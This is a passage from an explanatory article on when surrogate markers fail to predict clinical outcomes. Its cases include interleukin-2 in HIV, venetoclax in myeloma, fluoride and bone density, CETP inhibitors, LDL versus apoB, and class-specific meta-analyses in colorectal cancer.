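The other explanation is that the cells do help, or that interleukin-2 helps in some other way, but the drug's side effects cancel the benefit. In ESPRIT, 40 patients who received interleukin-2 had severe vascular events, most often blood clots in deep veins, compared with 14 in the control group (hazard ratio 2.80).

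If side effects were cancelling a real benefit, interleukin-2 should have reduced opportunistic diseases and increased deaths from other causes. In SILCAAT, 49 patients with interleukin-2 and 66 without it developed opportunistic diseases, while 70 and 60, respectively, died of other causes. These results loosely fit the prediction, but chance could explain both differences. In ESPRIT, which was larger and produced a larger rise in CD4 cells, 68 patients with interleukin-2 and 63 without it developed opportunistic diseases, while 97 and 106 died of other causes, so neither difference was in the predicted direction.

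ESPRIT contains a different hint of harm. Patients who entered with higher counts gained the most cells, yet they did relatively worse. The hazard ratio for opportunistic disease or death was 1.09 in patients who started at 450 or above and 0.83 in those who started below. The investigators had planned 12 such subgroup comparisons and did not correct for the number, so this too may be chance. If the harm is real, it could come from the added regulatory-type cells, from inflammation that the drug causes, or from both, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

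Earlier, smaller trials had suggested that interleukin-2 might reduce infections and deaths. Patients in those trials took only one or two antiviral drugs, and most still had a lot of virus in their blood, so the drug might help a small group of similar patients. The investigators thought the earlier results were more likely due to chance.

Didanosine had been approved on the basis of a rise in CD4 cells, but Chiron, which sponsored the SILCAAT trial, could not obtain accelerated approval for interleukin-2 on the same basis. In 2003 Chiron announced that it would stop supporting the trial. A part of the NIH took over as sponsor, though Chiron and later Novartis continued to provide funds. In the NIH's announcement of the results, *IL-2 Immunotherapy Fails to Benefit HIV-Infected Individuals Already Taking Antiretrovirals*, SILCAAT's leader, Yves Levy, said that the CD4 count was still a key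 measure of success for antiretroviral drugs but could not predict whether immune-based therapies would help.

### Venetoclax in myeloma

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies. Many patients live for years, so trials often measure progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. They also measure how deeply the cancer responds, and one of the strictest tests is for minimal residual disease, which a patient passes if the test finds fewer than one cancer cell in 100,000.

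Earlier drugs had improved both these measures and survival. In the CASTOR trial, for example, adding daratumumab, an antibody that attaches to myeloma cells, to the standard drugs bortezomib and dexamethasone improved progression-free survival. Sonneveld and colleagues later reported that the death rate was also about a quarter lower (hazard ratio 0.74).

The BELLINI trial added venetoclax to the same two standard drugs. Venetoclax blocks BCL-2, a protein that keeps cells from destroying themselves and that some myeloma cells need to survive. The investigators randomly assigned 194 patients to venetoclax and 97 to a placebo. All had received one to three earlier treatments. In a 2019 safety notice, the FDA published an analysis of data up to November 2018. *Venetoclax or placebo in combination with bortezomib and dexamethasone* (Kumar, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) reports the final analysis,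 with data up to March 2021. An earlier conference abstract, *Final Overall Survival Results from BELLINI, a Phase 3 Study of Venetoclax* (Dobkowska, Gasparetto and colleagues), and a news report, *Venetoclax Combo Achieves Mixed Results in Relapsed/Refractory Multiple Myeloma* (Cortese, 2025), give further details.

| Venetoclax v. placebo | Data to November 2018 | Data to March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
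| Median progression-free survival | 22.4 v. 11.5 months | 23.4 v. 11.4 months |
| Hazard ratio for progression or death | 0.63 (0.44 to 0.90) | 0.58 (0.43 to 0.78) |
| No detectable residual disease | 13.4% v. 1.0% | 15% v. 2% |
| Deaths | 41 (21%) v. 11 (11%) | 78 (40%) v. 36 (37%) |
| Hazard ratio for death | 2.03 (1.04 to 3.94) | 1.19 (0.80 to 1.77) |

Progression-free survival counts a death as an event, so it included the extra deaths. It still favoured venetoclax because the drug delayed progression in so many other patients.

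The excess deaths in the venetoclax group came early. Of the patients not recorded as dead by November 2018, 37 of 153 in the venetoclax group (24 percent) and 25 of 86 in the placebo group (29 percent) died by March 2021. This comparison is rough because the patients who survived the first period are no longer randomized groups. But it explains how the hazard ratio for death could fall from 2.03 to 1.19 even though the drug still had no demonstrated survival benefit.

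BELLINI looked like a surrogate paradox in 2018, but the final data are too imprecise to show whether venetoclax shortened lives overall. The confidence interval runs from a fifth fewer deaths to three-quarters more. The drug doubled progression-free survival without a clear gain in overall survival. Kumar and colleagues concluded that doctors should avoid it in the general population of patients whose myeloma has returned or resisted treatment.

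### What killed the patients in BELLINI

Infection is the most likely explanation for the extra deaths. Venetoclax lowers the number of neutrophils, white blood cells that fight bacteria, and severe shortages of them occurred in 30 percent of patients on venetoclax and 8 percent on placebo. Dobkowska and colleagues counted 12 deaths from adverse events in the venetoclax group and one in the placebo group. Nine of the 12 were from serious infection. Such harm is an off-target effect even if venetoclax causes it by blocking the protein it was designed to block.

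Yet infection doesn't clearly explain the early deaths. In the FDA's 2018 data, the two groups had about the same rates of serious infection (28.0 and 27.1 percent) and of severe side effects overall. If infection explains the difference in deaths, infections must have been fatal more often in patients on venetoclax. Genentech (2019), which co-developed venetoclax, said that no clear cause had been established. Most of the 78 deaths in the final analysis did not occur during treatment. But a later review, *Exploring the current molecular landscape and management of multiple myeloma patients*, attributes most of the deaths to infections, especially while the cancer was progressing.

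According to the same review, the deaths occurred mainly among patients whose cancer cells made little BCL-2 and lacked t(11;14), an exchange of material between chromosomes 11 and 14 that often accompanies dependence on BCL-2. This suggests that the benefit depends on how much the cancer needs BCL-2 but the side effects do not, so patients whose cancer does not need BCL-2 bear the risk for little gain.

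| Patients in BELLINI | Hazard ratio for progression or death | Hazard ratio for death |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.58 | 1.19 (0.80 to 1.77) |
| With t(11;14) | 0.17 | 0.61 (0.16 to 2.32) |
| With high BCL-2 | 0.36 | 0.70 (0.32 to 1.51) |
| With either | 0.32 | 0.82 (0.40 to 1.70) |
| With neither | not reported here | 1.38 (0.84 to 2.27) |

The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Every interval in the right-hand column includes 1, and the difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance (P of about 0.25). The investigators also made most of these comparisons after seeing the results.

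A second trial, CANOVA, enrolled only patients with t(11;14), the group in which venetoclax had looked best. *Venetoclax-Dexamethasone Versus Pomalidomide-Dexamethasone in t(11;14)-Positive Relapsed/Refractory Multiple Myeloma* (Popat, Beksac and colleagues, 2025) compared venetoclax with pomalidomide, an established myeloma drug, in 263 patients. Cancers responded in 62 percent of the venetoclax group and 35 percent of the pomalidomide group. But the improvement in progression-free survival, the trial's main outcome, was not statistically significant (hazard ratio 0.82, 0.60 to 1.14), and neither was the difference in deaths (0.86, 0.61 to 1.20).

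During treatment, 12 percent of the venetoclax group died, compared with 6 percent of the pomalidomide group. Patients who respond for longer also stay on treatment for longer, which could inflate the venetoclax figure. CANOVA did not confirm the large benefit that the BELLINI subgroup had suggested, and a high response rate was again followed by much less benefit than expected. CANOVA is an imperfect test of the subgroup result, however, because its patients had received more earlier treatments and its control group took an active drug.

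In March 2019, before anyone had settled the cause, the FDA stopped BELLINI from enrolling new patients and suspended enrolment in other myeloma trials of venetoclax. Patients who were benefiting could continue if they consented again. OncLive's *Venetoclax Plus Dexamethasone Misses PFS End Point in t(11;14) R/R Multiple Myeloma* reports that the FDA later lifted the hold on CANOVA after the organizers added measures to reduce the risk. The drug's label has carried a warning about myeloma since July 2019, and the FDA still advises against the BELLINI combination outside controlled trials. Venetoclax remains approved for certain leukaemias, where it is effective.

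The agency kept using the markers. In April 2024 its cancer advisers voted 12 to 0 that the evidence supported using minimal residual disease for accelerated approval in myeloma, as Targeted Oncology's *FDA's ODAC Votes 12 to 0* (2024) reports. But the FDA's draft guidance *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025) asks companies to plan a survival analysis as a safety check, even when they seek approval on a faster measure.

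### Sodium fluoride and bone density

Unlike the other drugs, fluoride increased the marker, bone density, far more than the successful drugs did. In *Effect of Fluoride Treatment on the Fracture Rate in Postmenopausal Women with Osteoporosis*, Riggs, Hodgson and colleagues (1990) gave 202 women calcium and either sodium fluoride or a placebo for four years. Fluoride raised bone density in the lower spine by 35 percent relative to placebo, but women taking it had 163 new spinal fractures, compared with 136 in the placebo group, a difference that chance could explain. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere, compared with 24 in the placebo group.

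Bisphosphonates, now the standard drugs for osteoporosis, raise bone density by much less. In a large trial that Black and colleagues reported in 1996, the bisphosphonate alendronate raised spinal bone density by about 6 percent relative to placebo and roughly halved new spinal fractures.

A scan measures the amount of mineral in bone, but strength also depends on the bone's structure, which bisphosphonates and fluoride affect differently. The body constantly removes old bone and replaces it with new bone. Bisphosphonates slow the removal, which preserves the existing structure and gives it time to take up more mineral. Fluoride stimulates the building of new bone and also enters the mineral crystals, which makes bone denser but can leave it poorly structured and brittle. Its effect also varies by site, and in the 1990 trial density fell by 4 percent in the forearm, where most of the bone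 is the compact kind that forms the shafts of long bones.

Fluoride failed before the large bisphosphonate trials had shown that bone density could work as a marker, so density had not yet been validated. In hindsight, though, the comparison is the same as in HIV, because a change in the marker goes with a benefit under one mechanism and not under another. Researchers have since pooled many trials to qualify bone density as a surrogate, but that does not make fluoride's 35 percent increase in density beneficial.

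### The net effect and the missing route

An outcome trial measures a drug's net effect, which is what patients and regulators most need to know. Randomization makes the groups alike in everything except the drug, so the comparison is fair even if nobody understands how the drug works. But investigators randomize the drug, not the marker, so the result does not show which causal route failed.

Suppose that in the D-M-Y model a new drug lowers M by 10 but does not affect D or change the risk. If each point of M adds 0.2 to the risk, the drug must have a benefit of 2 and an off-target harm of 2. If M adds nothing to the risk, the drug may have neither. The trial data are the same in both cases. These are the two explanations for interleukin-2, and a larger ESPRIT would have measured the net effect more precisely without showing which explanation was right.

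The reason interleukin-2 failed matters mainly for the next drug. If the extra CD4 cells were useless, another drug that adds the same kind of cells should also fail. If side effects cancelled a benefit, a safer drug might succeed. The investigators said they were uncertain whether their findings applied to interleukin-7, another immune-signalling protein. To learn which explanation is right, researchers would need to measure what the added cells can do, or test a drug that adds them without the same side effects. Records of what patients died from can only narrow the possibilities, as they did in BELLINI.

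### A list made of failures

Interleukin-2, venetoclax and fluoride show that a marker can fail when the mechanism changes, but they don't show how often this happens. They are well known because their markers failed. When a marker correctly predicts the effect of a drug with a new mechanism, the trial is seen as a success for the drug, and few people write about the marker. Suppose 20 drugs with new mechanisms improve an accepted marker and reach outcome trials, and the marker predicts the wrong outcome for 4 of them. A reader who sees only the published failures will count four failures and no successes, although the marker was right in the other 16 trials.

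The list also leaves out failures that remain hidden because no one ran an outcome trial, like the other four misleading results in the example. This is a realistic worry because surrogates support so many approvals. Drugs that do not improve the marker are missing too, since companies usually drop them. Some of these may have helped patients by another route, as interferon-gamma did in children with chronic granulomatous disease.

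To estimate how often markers fail for new drug mechanisms, researchers would have to list the drugs before anyone knew the outcomes and then follow all of them. No such list exists for CD4 counts or myeloma. The record for drugs that lower LDL cholesterol is closer to such a list, because large outcome trials have tested several classes with different mechanisms.

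## Genetic studies: why LDL cholesterol carried over to some new drugs and not others

LDL cholesterol is the main example of a marker that can remain valid when the drug mechanism changes. Researchers validated it on statins, and drugs from three other classes later lowered it and prevented heart attacks. CETP inhibitors also lowered it, but one of them, evacetrapib, did not reduce heart attacks in a trial of 12,000 people.

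The evidence for statins is unusually strong. In the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study of 1994, which enrolled 4,444 people with heart disease, simvastatin lowered LDL cholesterol by 35 percent, and 182 patients died in the simvastatin group compared with 256 in the placebo group. By 2010 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration had pooled 26 statin trials with 170,000 participants. Each 1 mmol/L (39 mg/dL) reduction in LDL cut major vascular events by about a fifth. These events were mainly heart attacks, strokes and procedures to reopen arteries. But statins also reduce inflammation, so these trials could not show whether lowering LDL in another way would help as much.

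### Newer drugs that lower LDL

In 2016 Silverman and colleagues pooled 49 trials of nine ways to lower LDL, with 312,175 participants, and grouped them by mechanism (Newswise, *Study compares CV risk reduction of statin vs nonstatin therapies*). *Reducing LDL-C reduces subsequent cardiovascular risk* (Micieli and Milligan, 2016) reports that, in these trials, each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL with statins lowered the risk of a major vascular event by 23 percent (relative risk 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.71 to 0.84). The reduction was almost the same, 25 percent (0.75, 0.66 to 0.86), for diet, bile acid sequestrants, ileal bypass surgery and ezetimibe combined.

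For the other drugs, Silverman and colleagues compared the observed relative risk with the one they expected from the fall in LDL.

| Drug class | Observed | Expected | P for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibrates | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Niacin | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| PCSK9 inhibitors | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| CETP inhibitors | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.002 |

The PCSK9 figures came from early data, before the dedicated outcome trials had finished. CETP inhibitors were the only class that did significantly worse than expected from their effect on LDL.

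Given the figure of 0.77, a later trial of a drug that lowers LDL by *x* mg/dL should have a hazard ratio of about 0.77^(*x*/39). The table applies this formula to the main outcome trials of three newer drug classes, reported by Cannon and colleagues (2015), Sabatine and colleagues (2017) and Nissen and colleagues (2023).

| Drug (trial) | Patients | Median follow-up | Extra fall in LDL | Predicted hazard ratio | Observed hazard ratio |
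|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ezetimibe (IMPROVE-IT) | 18,144 | 6.0 years | 16 mg/dL | 0.90 | 0.94 (0.89 to 0.99) |
| Evolocumab, a PCSK9 antibody (FOURIER) | 27,564 | 2.2 years | 56 mg/dL | 0.69 | 0.85 (0.79 to 0.92) |
| Bempedoic acid (CLEAR Outcomes) | 13,970 | 3.4 years | 29 mg/dL | 0.82 | 0.87 (0.79 to 0.96) |

LDL correctly predicted that all three drugs would help, but all three observed benefits were smaller than predicted, and for evolocumab the gap is too large to be chance. Part of the reason is that the benefit grows over time. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) reports that patients get only about half of the later benefit in the first year of statin treatment. FOURIER, the evolocumab trial, was short, and its reduction in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths grew from 16 percent in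 the first year to 25 percent afterwards. The trials also counted somewhat different events, so the rule for predicting benefit from LDL can only be approximate.

Doctors now rely on LDL heavily for drugs that act on PCSK9. Enlicitide, the first PCSK9 inhibitor in pill form, won approval in July 2026 without outcome data (Campbell, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, 2026). Ray, a cardiologist who has led several lipid trials, told Campbell that lowering LDL through five different pathways had produced benefits and that he expected the same from enlicitide. Later evidence from another drug also supports relying on LDL. In November 2026, the first results of the ORION-4 trial showed fewer major cardiovascular events with inclisiran, which stops the liver from making PCSK9, than with placebo (2 Minute Medicine, *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular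 events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results*, 2026).

### A shared last step

Statins, ezetimibe, bempedoic acid and PCSK9 inhibitors all lower LDL by increasing the number of LDL receptors on liver cells. These surface proteins bind LDL particles in the blood and pull them into the cell whole. Statins and bempedoic acid slow the liver's production of cholesterol at different steps. With either drug, or with ezetimibe, the liver runs short of cholesterol and makes more receptors. PCSK9 inhibitors block a protein that causes receptors to be destroyed, so more of them stay in place.

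LDL cholesterol is the amount of cholesterol that LDL particles carry, not the number of particles. Doctors can estimate the number by measuring the protein apolipoprotein B (apoB), because each LDL particle contains one molecule of it. Some related particles that also damage arteries contain one molecule each too.

Suppose a patient has 100 particles, each carrying 10 units of cholesterol, for 1,000 units in total. One drug removes 30 whole particles, which leaves 700 units. Another removes only 15 particles but lowers the cholesterol in each of the other 85 to about 8.2 units, which also leaves about 700. An LDL cholesterol test would give the same result for both drugs. But if damage to arteries depends on the number of particles, the second drug will do about half as much good, because it removes half as many.

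### Four CETP inhibitors

Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL and related particles, and moves triglycerides, another kind of fat, the other way. Blocking it keeps more cholesterol in HDL. Companies developed CETP inhibitors mainly to raise HDL cholesterol, but the stronger ones also lowered LDL cholesterol. Armitage and colleagues compare the four CETP inhibitors that reached large outcome trials, in which almost all the patients were also taking statins.

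| | Torcetrapib | Dalcetrapib | Evacetrapib | Anacetrapib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | ILLUMINATE | dal-OUTCOMES | ACCELERATE | REVEAL |
| Patients | 15,067 | 15,871 | 12,092 | 30,449 |
| Follow-up (months) | 18 | 31 | 26 | 49 |
| HDL cholesterol | +70% | +27% | +132% | +104% |
| LDL cholesterol | −28% | 0 | −37% | −41% or −17% |
| ApoB | −15% | 0 | −19% | −18% |
| Systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | +5.4 | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
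| Main outcome, drug v. placebo | 6.2% v. 5.0% | 8.3% v. 8.0% | 12.9% v. 12.8% | 10.8% v. 11.8% |
| Hazard ratio | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) |

Torcetrapib improved both LDL and HDL cholesterol but increased deaths. The investigators stopped the trial early after 93 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 59 in the control group, with more deaths from both cardiovascular and other causes. The drug also raised blood pressure, probably because it raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Armitage and colleagues think the higher blood pressure outweighed any benefit from the lipid changes. This was an off-target effect, so the trial does not show that lowering LDL is useless, but a regulator who approved torcetrapib on its lipid results would still have approved a harmful drug.

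Dalcetrapib raised HDL without changing LDL or apoB, so its trial is the cleanest test of whether raising HDL helps. Armitage and colleagues estimated from observational data that the rise in HDL would have cut coronary disease by about 11 percent if HDL were protective and half of its effect could be gained within a few years. The trial's confidence interval excludes a benefit that large. They still call the trial inconclusive because it stopped early and enrolled patients who had just had a heart attack or unstable angina, whose next event may depend less on lipids.

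Evacetrapib is the hardest case to explain if LDL cholesterol is a reliable surrogate. It lowered LDL cholesterol by 29 mg/dL, as much as bempedoic acid did, and had no known off-target effect large enough to hide the benefit. The 0.77 rule predicts a hazard ratio of 0.82, which is well outside the trial's confidence interval. ApoB fell by much less than LDL cholesterol, and Armitage and colleagues estimate that the fall in apoB would have reduced events by about 9 percent in so short a trial, which is just at the edge of the confidence interval.

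**Anacetrapib** was the only one of the four to reduce events. A routine laboratory test found that it lowered LDL cholesterol by 41 percent, or 26 mg/dL. The investigators also used a more accurate method, beta quantification, in some of the patients and found a reduction of only 17 percent, or 11 mg/dL. For these two reductions, the 0.77 rule gives predicted hazard ratios of 0.84 and 0.93, and the trial's result was 0.91. So LDL cholesterol seemed to fail as a predictor partly because the routine test overstated the reduction. CETP inhibitors make that test less accurate when LDL is already low. Merck did not seek approval for anacetrapib, which also builds up in body fat.

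The measurement problem does not fully explain evacetrapib's failure, because the ACCELERATE investigators told Armitage and colleagues that they had used beta quantification. The trial's length may explain some of it, since ACCELERATE ended after little more than two years. In REVEAL, patients on anacetrapib did little better than those on placebo for the first two years. The benefit appeared after that, so anacetrapib might also have looked like a failure if REVEAL had ended as early as ACCELERATE.

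### Drug trials by inheritance

Drug trials alone can't show whether the weak results came from blocking CETP or from the particular drugs. Studies of people born with less active CETP can help answer that question, using a method called Mendelian randomization.

Researchers start with the gene for the protein that a drug acts on and look for common variants in or near it that change the marker. In effect, carriers of such a variant have been taking a weak dose of the drug since conception. Each parent passes on one of their two copies of a gene at random, so people with and without the variant should be alike in other ways, as the two groups in a drug trial are. Researchers compare how often carriers and non-carriers have heart attacks, then scale each gene's result to the same change in the marker so that they can compare mechanisms.

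Ference, Kastelein and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Genetic Variants Related to CETP Inhibitors and Statins*, did this with 102,837 people, 13,821 of whom had had a major cardiovascular event. They combined eight variants into a CETP score, in which a higher score means less active CETP. The half of the participants with higher scores had 2.15 mg/dL less LDL cholesterol, and their odds of an event were 0.964 times those of the other half. Scaled to a 10 mg/dL difference in LDL, the odds ratio is

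0.964^(10/2.15) = 0.843

They repeated the calculation for the targets of three other drug classes.

| Gene for the target of | Odds ratio per 10 mg/dL lower LDL cholesterol | Odds ratio per 10 mg/dL lower apoB |
|---|---|---|
| CETP inhibitors | 0.843 (0.788 to 0.901) | 0.781 (0.708 to 0.861) |
| Statins | 0.834 (0.775 to 0.896) | 0.794 (0.725 to 0.871) |
| PCSK9 inhibitors | 0.824 (0.774 to 0.876) | 0.787 (0.729 to 0.849) |
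| Ezetimibe | 0.839 (0.773 to 0.911) | 0.786 (0.703 to 0.879) |

The results for the four genes are almost identical. Based on this table, a CETP inhibitor should work as well as a statin for the same fall in LDL. Earlier genetic studies had also pointed to a modest benefit and helped persuade companies that CETP was a good target, but the drug trials that followed were disappointing.

### Where cholesterol and particles part company

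Ference and colleagues suspected that the difference arose because the trial patients were taking statins. They therefore gave each person a second score, based on variants in the gene for the protein that statins block, with a high score mimicking the effect of taking a statin. They then compared the effect of the CETP score in people with low and high statin scores.

| | Lower LDL cholesterol with a high CETP score | Lower apoB with a high CETP score | Odds ratio for an event |
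|---|---|---|---|
| Low statin score (like a CETP inhibitor alone) | 2.21 mg/dL | 2.06 mg/dL | 0.946 (0.921 to 0.972) |
| High statin score (like a CETP inhibitor added to a statin) | 2.08 mg/dL | 0.59 mg/dL | 0.985 (0.959 to 1.012) |

LDL cholesterol was lower by about the same amount in both rows, but in the second row apoB and risk were hardly lower. Likewise, in the drug trials, adding a CETP inhibitor to a statin lowered LDL cholesterol by much more than apoB. Ference and colleagues do not know why the combination does this, but suggest that it may redistribute cholesterol between HDL and LDL particles.

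This comparison is weak evidence on its own. Only 18,312 participants had apoB measurements, the figure of 0.59 is compatible with no difference, and the evidence that the statin score changed the effect of the CETP score was modest (P = 0.04).

A second test is more convincing. Ference and colleagues found 21 variants across the genome that change LDL cholesterol at least twice as much as apoB. They compared these with 36 variants that change both together, using data from about 184,000 people, a third of whom had coronary heart disease. The 21 variants protected people much less per 10 mg/dL reduction in LDL cholesterol (odds ratio 0.916, against 0.831 for the 36), but the two sets protected them about equally per 10 mg/dL reduction in apoB (0.772 and 0.788). So risk fell with the number of particles, whichever genes had lowered it.

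This fits what researchers think happens in arteries. Damage begins when particles get trapped in the artery wall, and how often that happens depends more on the number of particles in the blood than on how much cholesterol each one carries.

The statin trials had therefore validated LDL cholesterol, a proxy for particle number, which is closer to the cause. In the D-M-Y model, particle number would be D and LDL cholesterol would be M. The two fell together while every successful drug removed whole particles, and diverged only when a drug changed how much cholesterol each particle carried.

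For evacetrapib, Ference and colleagues calculated that the fall in LDL cholesterol should have reduced events by 13 to 19 percent. They put the fall in apoB at 15 percent rather than 19, and calculated that it should have reduced events by only 5 to 8 percent. The trial could easily have missed a benefit that small. These calculations are less convincing because they were made after ACCELERATE had failed. But Ference and colleagues also predicted that anacetrapib's benefit would match its effect on apoB when they knew only that REVEAL had succeeded. When the full results appeared, Armitage and colleagues found that the fall in apoB could account for the whole benefit.

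Other drugs besides CETP inhibitors also lower LDL cholesterol by a larger percentage than apoB. Armitage and colleagues list falls of 23 percent in LDL cholesterol and 13 percent in apoB for ezetimibe, and 20 and 12 percent for bempedoic acid. Some gap is normal because apoB is also found on particles other than LDL, and these figures come from different trials. Still, before the outcome trials, it would have been hard to tell from these percentages alone that evacetrapib was the drug that would fail. Its short trial probably contributed to its failure, along with its mechanism.

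### HDL cholesterol

Most genetic evidence does not support the idea that HDL cholesterol protects against heart attacks. In 2012, Voight and colleagues studied a variant that raises HDL cholesterol by about 5 mg/dL without changing other lipids. If HDL were protective, carriers should have had 13 percent fewer heart attacks, but they had about as many as non-carriers (odds ratio 0.99, 0.88 to 1.11).

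The evidence from CETP variants is similar. Armitage and colleagues describe a study by Millwood and colleagues of 151,217 people in China, in which the variants raised HDL cholesterol but did not lower LDL cholesterol. Carriers had no clear reduction in vascular events (odds ratio 0.97, 0.91 to 1.04). Changing HDL cholesterol therefore seems to have little or no effect on vascular events, as the dalcetrapib results also suggest.

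### What genes cannot show

Mendelian randomization depends on three assumptions. The genetic variants must change the drug's target or the marker. They must not be more common in people who are at higher or lower risk for other reasons, such as ancestry. And they must affect the outcome only through the pathway under study. This last assumption resembles the requirement that a drug's whole effect pass through the marker, and is just as hard to prove. Ference and colleagues adjusted for ancestry and used a statistical method that can detect some violations of the third assumption.

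Even if all three hold, a variant differs from a drug because it acts for a lifetime and usually has a small effect. In the table of four genes, 10 mg/dL less LDL cholesterol from variants in the statin target is associated with an odds ratio of 0.834. Over 39 mg/dL that compounds to about 0.49, or half the risk, while the same reduction in a statin trial prevents about a quarter of events. The genetic figure therefore shows whether a mechanism is likely to help, but overstates the benefit of a few years of treatment. The genetic data also cannot rule out that very high HDL cholesterol is harmful, because the CETP variants raised it by only about 5 mg/dL, while evacetrapib raised it by about 60.

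Genetic studies also can't predict the off-target effects of a particular molecule. No study of CETP variants could have predicted that torcetrapib would raise aldosterone. But these studies can help identify such an effect afterwards. In Ference and colleagues' data, average systolic pressure was 127.5 mm Hg in people with high CETP scores and 127.3 in the rest. That difference may be due to chance, and even scaled up to torcetrapib's effect on HDL, it comes to only about 1.4 mm Hg. Torcetrapib raised pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, so most of the rise probably came from the molecule itself and not from blocking CETP.

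A trial reported in November 2026 shows that good genetic evidence can mislead. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is an LDL-like particle with an extra protein attached, and people who inherit high levels have more heart disease. In the Lp(a)HORIZON trial, the drug pelacarsen lowered it by 78 percent, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026), but did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events in 8,323 patients who already had cardiovascular disease. Ray told Campbell that he still considers Lp(a) a cause of disease. He suggested that treatment might have to start earlier, last longer, or go to people whose levels are higher or whose other risks are uncontrolled. Any of these explanations could be right, but the trial did not test them. The effects of having low Lp(a) for life did not reliably predict the effects of lowering it late in life.

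### Obicetrapib, a fifth CETP inhibitor

A better test of CETP inhibition is under way with obicetrapib. BioPharma Dive reports that the drug lowered LDL cholesterol by 33 percent relative to placebo in the BROADWAY trial, where most patients were already taking other lipid drugs. Patients taking it also had 21 percent fewer cardiovascular events, according to MarketBeat, but this was an exploratory analysis in a trial designed to measure LDL. Obicetrapib also roughly halves Lp(a), which looked like another reason for optimism before the pelacarsen result.

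The European Commission approved obicetrapib for high cholesterol in September 2026, before its outcome trial, PREVAIL, had finished. The approval requires the company to submit the trial's final results (secwatch.observer, *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide*, 2026). The Commission therefore still accepted LDL cholesterol as a sufficient basis for approval in the one drug class where it had failed as a surrogate.

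PREVAIL began in March 2022 and has enrolled more than 9,500 patients, according to its sponsor, NewAmsterdam Pharma. Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026* reports that the company planned an interim analysis for the last quarter of 2026, once every patient had been followed for at least two and a half years, and expected the result in the first quarter of 2027. Since anacetrapib's benefit took more than two years to appear, a weak interim result would not rule out a later benefit. Unless the trial stops early for efficacy, the company expects it to finish by the end of 2027.

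## Pooled trials across drug classes, and what regulators conclude from them

Silverman and colleagues compared the benefit of each class of LDL-lowering drug with the benefit expected from its reduction in LDL. A more general statistical method fits a line through the results of many trials. It can show whether two drug classes share the same relationship between marker and outcome, but only once both classes have outcome trials, and regulators usually have to decide before then.

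### A line through many trials

The biostatisticians Daniels and Hughes published the standard version in 1997. A trial's estimates of the effects on the surrogate and on the outcome both contain chance errors, and the errors are related because they come from the same patients. The model allows for this and then describes the true effects:

effect on outcome = λ₀ + λ₁ × (effect on surrogate) + a random departure with variance ψ²

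The slope, λ₁, is the change in the effect on the outcome for each unit of effect on the surrogate. If it is zero, the effect on the surrogate does not predict the effect on the outcome. The intercept, λ₀, is the effect on the outcome of a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged, and it should be zero for a good surrogate. The residual variance, ψ², measures how far trials fall from the line, and it should also be zero or close to it.

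In the D-M-Y model, the old drugs have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.8. A hypothetical class of new drugs lowers M directly, but each drug adds an off-target harm of 3, which is the intercept for the class. The slope is 0.2 because only that part of the risk runs through the marker. The table shows three trials of each class and the line an analyst would get by pooling all six.

| Change in M | Change in Y, old class | Change in Y, new class | Pooled line |
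|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −4 | +2 | −1 |
| −10 | −8 | +1 | −3.5 |
| −15 | −12 | 0 | −6 |

Within each class the marker predicts perfectly (R² of 1), but the pooled R² is 0.16, and the pooled line is wrong for all six trials. A weak pooled result can mean that the marker is useless or that it works differently in different classes. Distinguishing the two requires analyzing each class separately.

### Colorectal cancer, class by class

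Progression-free survival looked like an excellent surrogate for overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer when trials tested only chemotherapy. Ciani and colleagues later found a weaker relationship between the two across 101 trials published between 2003 and 2013, which also covered newer targeted drugs. They judged progression-free survival an acceptable surrogate but advised against using tumour response, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount on a scan. They also warned that the good results from chemotherapy trials might not apply to other drug classes.

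In *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships*, Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2019) reanalysed part of this collection, fitting a separate line for each of three drug classes: chemotherapy, anti-EGFR antibodies (which block a receptor that signals cancer cells to grow) and anti-angiogenic drugs (which stop tumours from growing new blood vessels).

They first asked how well tumour response predicts progression-free survival. They measured the effect on response as a log odds ratio and the effect on progression-free survival as a log hazard ratio. More responses should mean slower progression, so the slope relating the two effects should be negative. Brackets show 95 percent credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

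| Class | Trials | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 17 | −0.05 (−0.16 to 0.03) | −0.26 (−0.40 to −0.10) |
| Anti-EGFR | 8 | −0.20 (−0.42 to 0.03) | −0.14 (−0.37 to 0.02) |
| Anti-angiogenic | 10 | 0.07 (−0.08 to 0.23) | −0.79 (−1.20 to −0.46) |

Suppose a new drug doubles the odds of a response. If it is a chemotherapy, the predicted hazard ratio for progression or death is

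e^(−0.05 − 0.26 × ln 2) = 0.79

The same calculation gives 0.75 for an anti-EGFR drug and 0.62 for an anti-angiogenic drug, so the same change in the marker predicts a 21 percent reduction in one class and a 38 percent reduction in another.

The difference between chemotherapy and anti-angiogenic drugs is probably real, since the intervals for their slopes do not overlap. A drug that cuts off a tumour's blood supply can stop the tumour from growing without shrinking it much, which may explain why each extra response goes with a larger delay in progression.

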